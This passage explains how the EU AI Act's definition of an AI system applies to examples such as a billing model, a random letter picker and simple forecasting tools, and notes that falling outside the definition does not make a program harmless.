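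The Commission's non-binding guidelines also exclude some very simple tools. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) gives the example of a program that makes forecasts from an average.

The billing model would therefore probably count as an AI system even if the company ran it at a temperature of 0 and made its answers perfectly repeatable. A program that picked at random between two prewritten letters probably would not count as one, although its choice would be harder to predict.

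The definition determines which systems the Act covers, not which ones are dangerous. Privacy World notes that the Act places no obligations on many AI systems, because its main rules apply to prohibited and high-risk uses. A simple program outside the definition can still do serious harm, for example by cutting off people's electricity because of a badly written rule.
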